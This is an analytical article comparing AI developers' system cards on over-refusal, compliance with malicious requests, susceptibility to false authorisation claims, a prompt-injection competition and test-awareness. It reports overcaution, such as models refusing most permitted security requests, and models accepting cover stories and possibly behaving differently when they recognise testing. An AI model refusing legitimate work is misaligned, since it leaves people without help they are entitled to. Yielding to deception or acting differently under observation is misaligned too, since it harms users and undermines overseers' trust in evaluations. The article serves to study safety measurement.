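This trade-off wasn't inevitable for Anthropic. Opus 4.8, released a month before Sonnet 5, did better than it on both measures, and Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on both. But Sonnet models are smaller and cheaper than Anthropic's best ones, so the company may not have been able to make Sonnet 5 as good at telling malicious requests from harmless ones. No model in this table beats Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5 on both measures. Across those three, in that order, over-refusal falls from 10.84% to 0.36%, while compliance with malicious requests rises from 3.79% to 9.75%.

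Sonnet 5 wasn't stricter about everything. It refused 84.68% of 112 malicious tasks that involved operating a computer, almost the same as Sonnet 4.6. On the standard single-message test, it did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 both at answering harmless requests and at refusing harmful ones, but the two kinds of error came from different topics. Sonnet 5 was more cautious about harmless questions on explosives, such as those about safety procedures, and gave more specific dosing advice on illegal drugs. A model that becomes stricter on one topic and more permissive on another can do worse on both overall rates, even if it is just as good at telling harmful from harmless requests within each topic.

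According to Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, the model over-refused substantially less than Opus 4.7 and was better at refusing malicious requests, though the two findings come from different parts of the company's testing. Opus 5.5, from September 2026, shows the trade-off again, this time towards helping more. Anthropic reports that, of the models compared, it helped with permitted security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often. A looser threshold for refusing would explain both results, but we would need the actual rates to tell whether the model's ability to distinguish malicious requests from permitted ones also changed.

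### Persuasion and false context in the system cards

The requests in the coding test, as written, either break Anthropic's policy or comply with it, so the test doesn't show how the models respond to manipulation. The company's conversation tests come closer to measuring this, because the simulated user has tactics for steering the model towards harm. But Anthropic reports one success rate for each topic and doesn't separate attempts that use persuasion from those that use false context.

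The most relevant evidence comes from experts who read conversations from tests about elections. They found that Sonnet 5 was sometimes more receptive than Sonnet 4.6 to a sympathetic reason for a request, such as a claim that the user was doing authorised security testing. The answers Anthropic reviewed gave no meaningful help. Sonnet 5 also asked about the purpose of cybersecurity requests earlier, before starting work. This gives users a chance to explain their purpose, though they may lie about it.

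The experts found a similar weakness in Fable 5.1, which was somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to context that made a harmful request seem legitimate. For example, it was slightly more likely to speak as an extremist when the user called the task an academic or historical exercise. In a separate automated audit, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

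Fable 5.1 had the lowest over-refusal of the recent models and accepted false context on some topics, which fits the idea that models that refuse fewer harmless requests are easier to deceive. Sonnet 5's results don't fit that idea, because it refused more harmless requests than Sonnet 4.6 but was more receptive to some cover stories. Neither case is strong evidence, because Anthropic describes these tendencies in words rather than numbers, and the topics where the models accepted false context aren't the ones where over-refusal changed most.

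Anthropic could test the idea by adding the same claim of authorisation to the harmful and permitted requests in its coding test, which already has equal numbers of both.

### OpenAI's and Google's models

OpenAI's system cards for o1 and o3-mini also gave absolute figures for both over-refusal and jailbreak resistance. Their main tests, XSTest and StrongREJECT, are public, so outsiders can run them on other developers' models, but they have the same ceiling problem. OpenAI later used average helpfulness for safe-completion training, which makes over-refusal harder to track.

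Absolute rates are much more useful than changes from an earlier model. Suppose a developer reports only that over-refusal rose by 6 points and compliance with malicious requests fell by 16, roughly the changes from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. If over-refusal started at 3% and compliance at 23%, discrimination hardly changed. If they started at 30% and 17%, discrimination rose from about 1.5 to 2.7, a large improvement.

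Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 also compares it directly with OpenAI and Google models, but only for prompt injection. Gray Swan ran a one-week competition in which experts attacked models without knowing which model they were attacking.

| Model | Developer | Successful attack attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 0.19% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.19% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 1.41% |
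| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 3.08% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 6.66% |

The Claude models ran without their additional safeguards, while the others ran as their developers normally offer them, possibly with filters. That makes the Claude results more impressive. But resisting instructions hidden in a web page is different from resisting a user who lies or pleads. The competition also didn't measure over-refusal, so a model could do well by ignoring legitimate instructions in the documents it reads.

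### Private tests and automated graders

Anthropic has good reasons to keep many of its tests private. In its Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic says that overlap between its alignment tests and training could make the results less reliable, so, with a few marked exceptions, the tests don't use the same tools, prompts or detailed scenarios as training. It also warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist those attacks and fail against new ones. Publishing harmful prompts that work could also help attackers.

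Outsiders can't check how closely the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones, and this resemblance strongly affects over-refusal. An outside organisation could reduce this problem by writing the prompts itself and keeping them secret from every developer.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's growing reliance on automated evaluation, with Claude models judging other Claude models. A grader from the same family may overlook the same problems as the model it grades. Mowshowitz also argues that a developer whose model passes every test for a property should either accept that the model has the property or write better tests.

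Small changes in grading can affect a safety score as much as changes in the model. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on harmful requests came from requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details meant to reduce harm. For example, it declined to give an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades such answers strictly and counted many of them as unsafe even though they discouraged drug use. A more lenient grader would have given Fable 5.1 a higher safety score for the same answers.

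Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. So far, the company has found only modest effects on behaviour. If these effects grew, a model might refuse harmful requests more often in tests than in real use.

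### The model alone and the complete product

Most of these figures describe the model without its safety classifiers, so they are better for studying training but less useful for predicting what users will experience. With its default safeguards on, Sonnet 5 scored zero on three benchmarks of finding or exploiting software flaws. Without those safeguards, it reproduced 52.7% of the known flaws in CyberGym, one of the three.

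The gap can be just as large for permitted work. In Anthropic's coding test, Opus 4.8 failed to help with about 5% of the dual-use and harmless requests. In *CyberDualEval*, it refused 93% of the lower-risk requests for code proving that a flaw is real. The two tests used different requests, and many of Anthropic's were probably less sensitive, so filters may not explain the whole gap. But a security worker who relied on the 5% figure could greatly underestimate how often the model would refuse their requests.

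Anthropic reports prompt injection results both with and without safeguards. In its browser test, the safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 with reasoning turned on from 31.5% to 0.08%. The results don't include how often the same safeguards interrupt harmless browsing, so we can't tell how much of the reduction comes from better detection and how much from blocking more.
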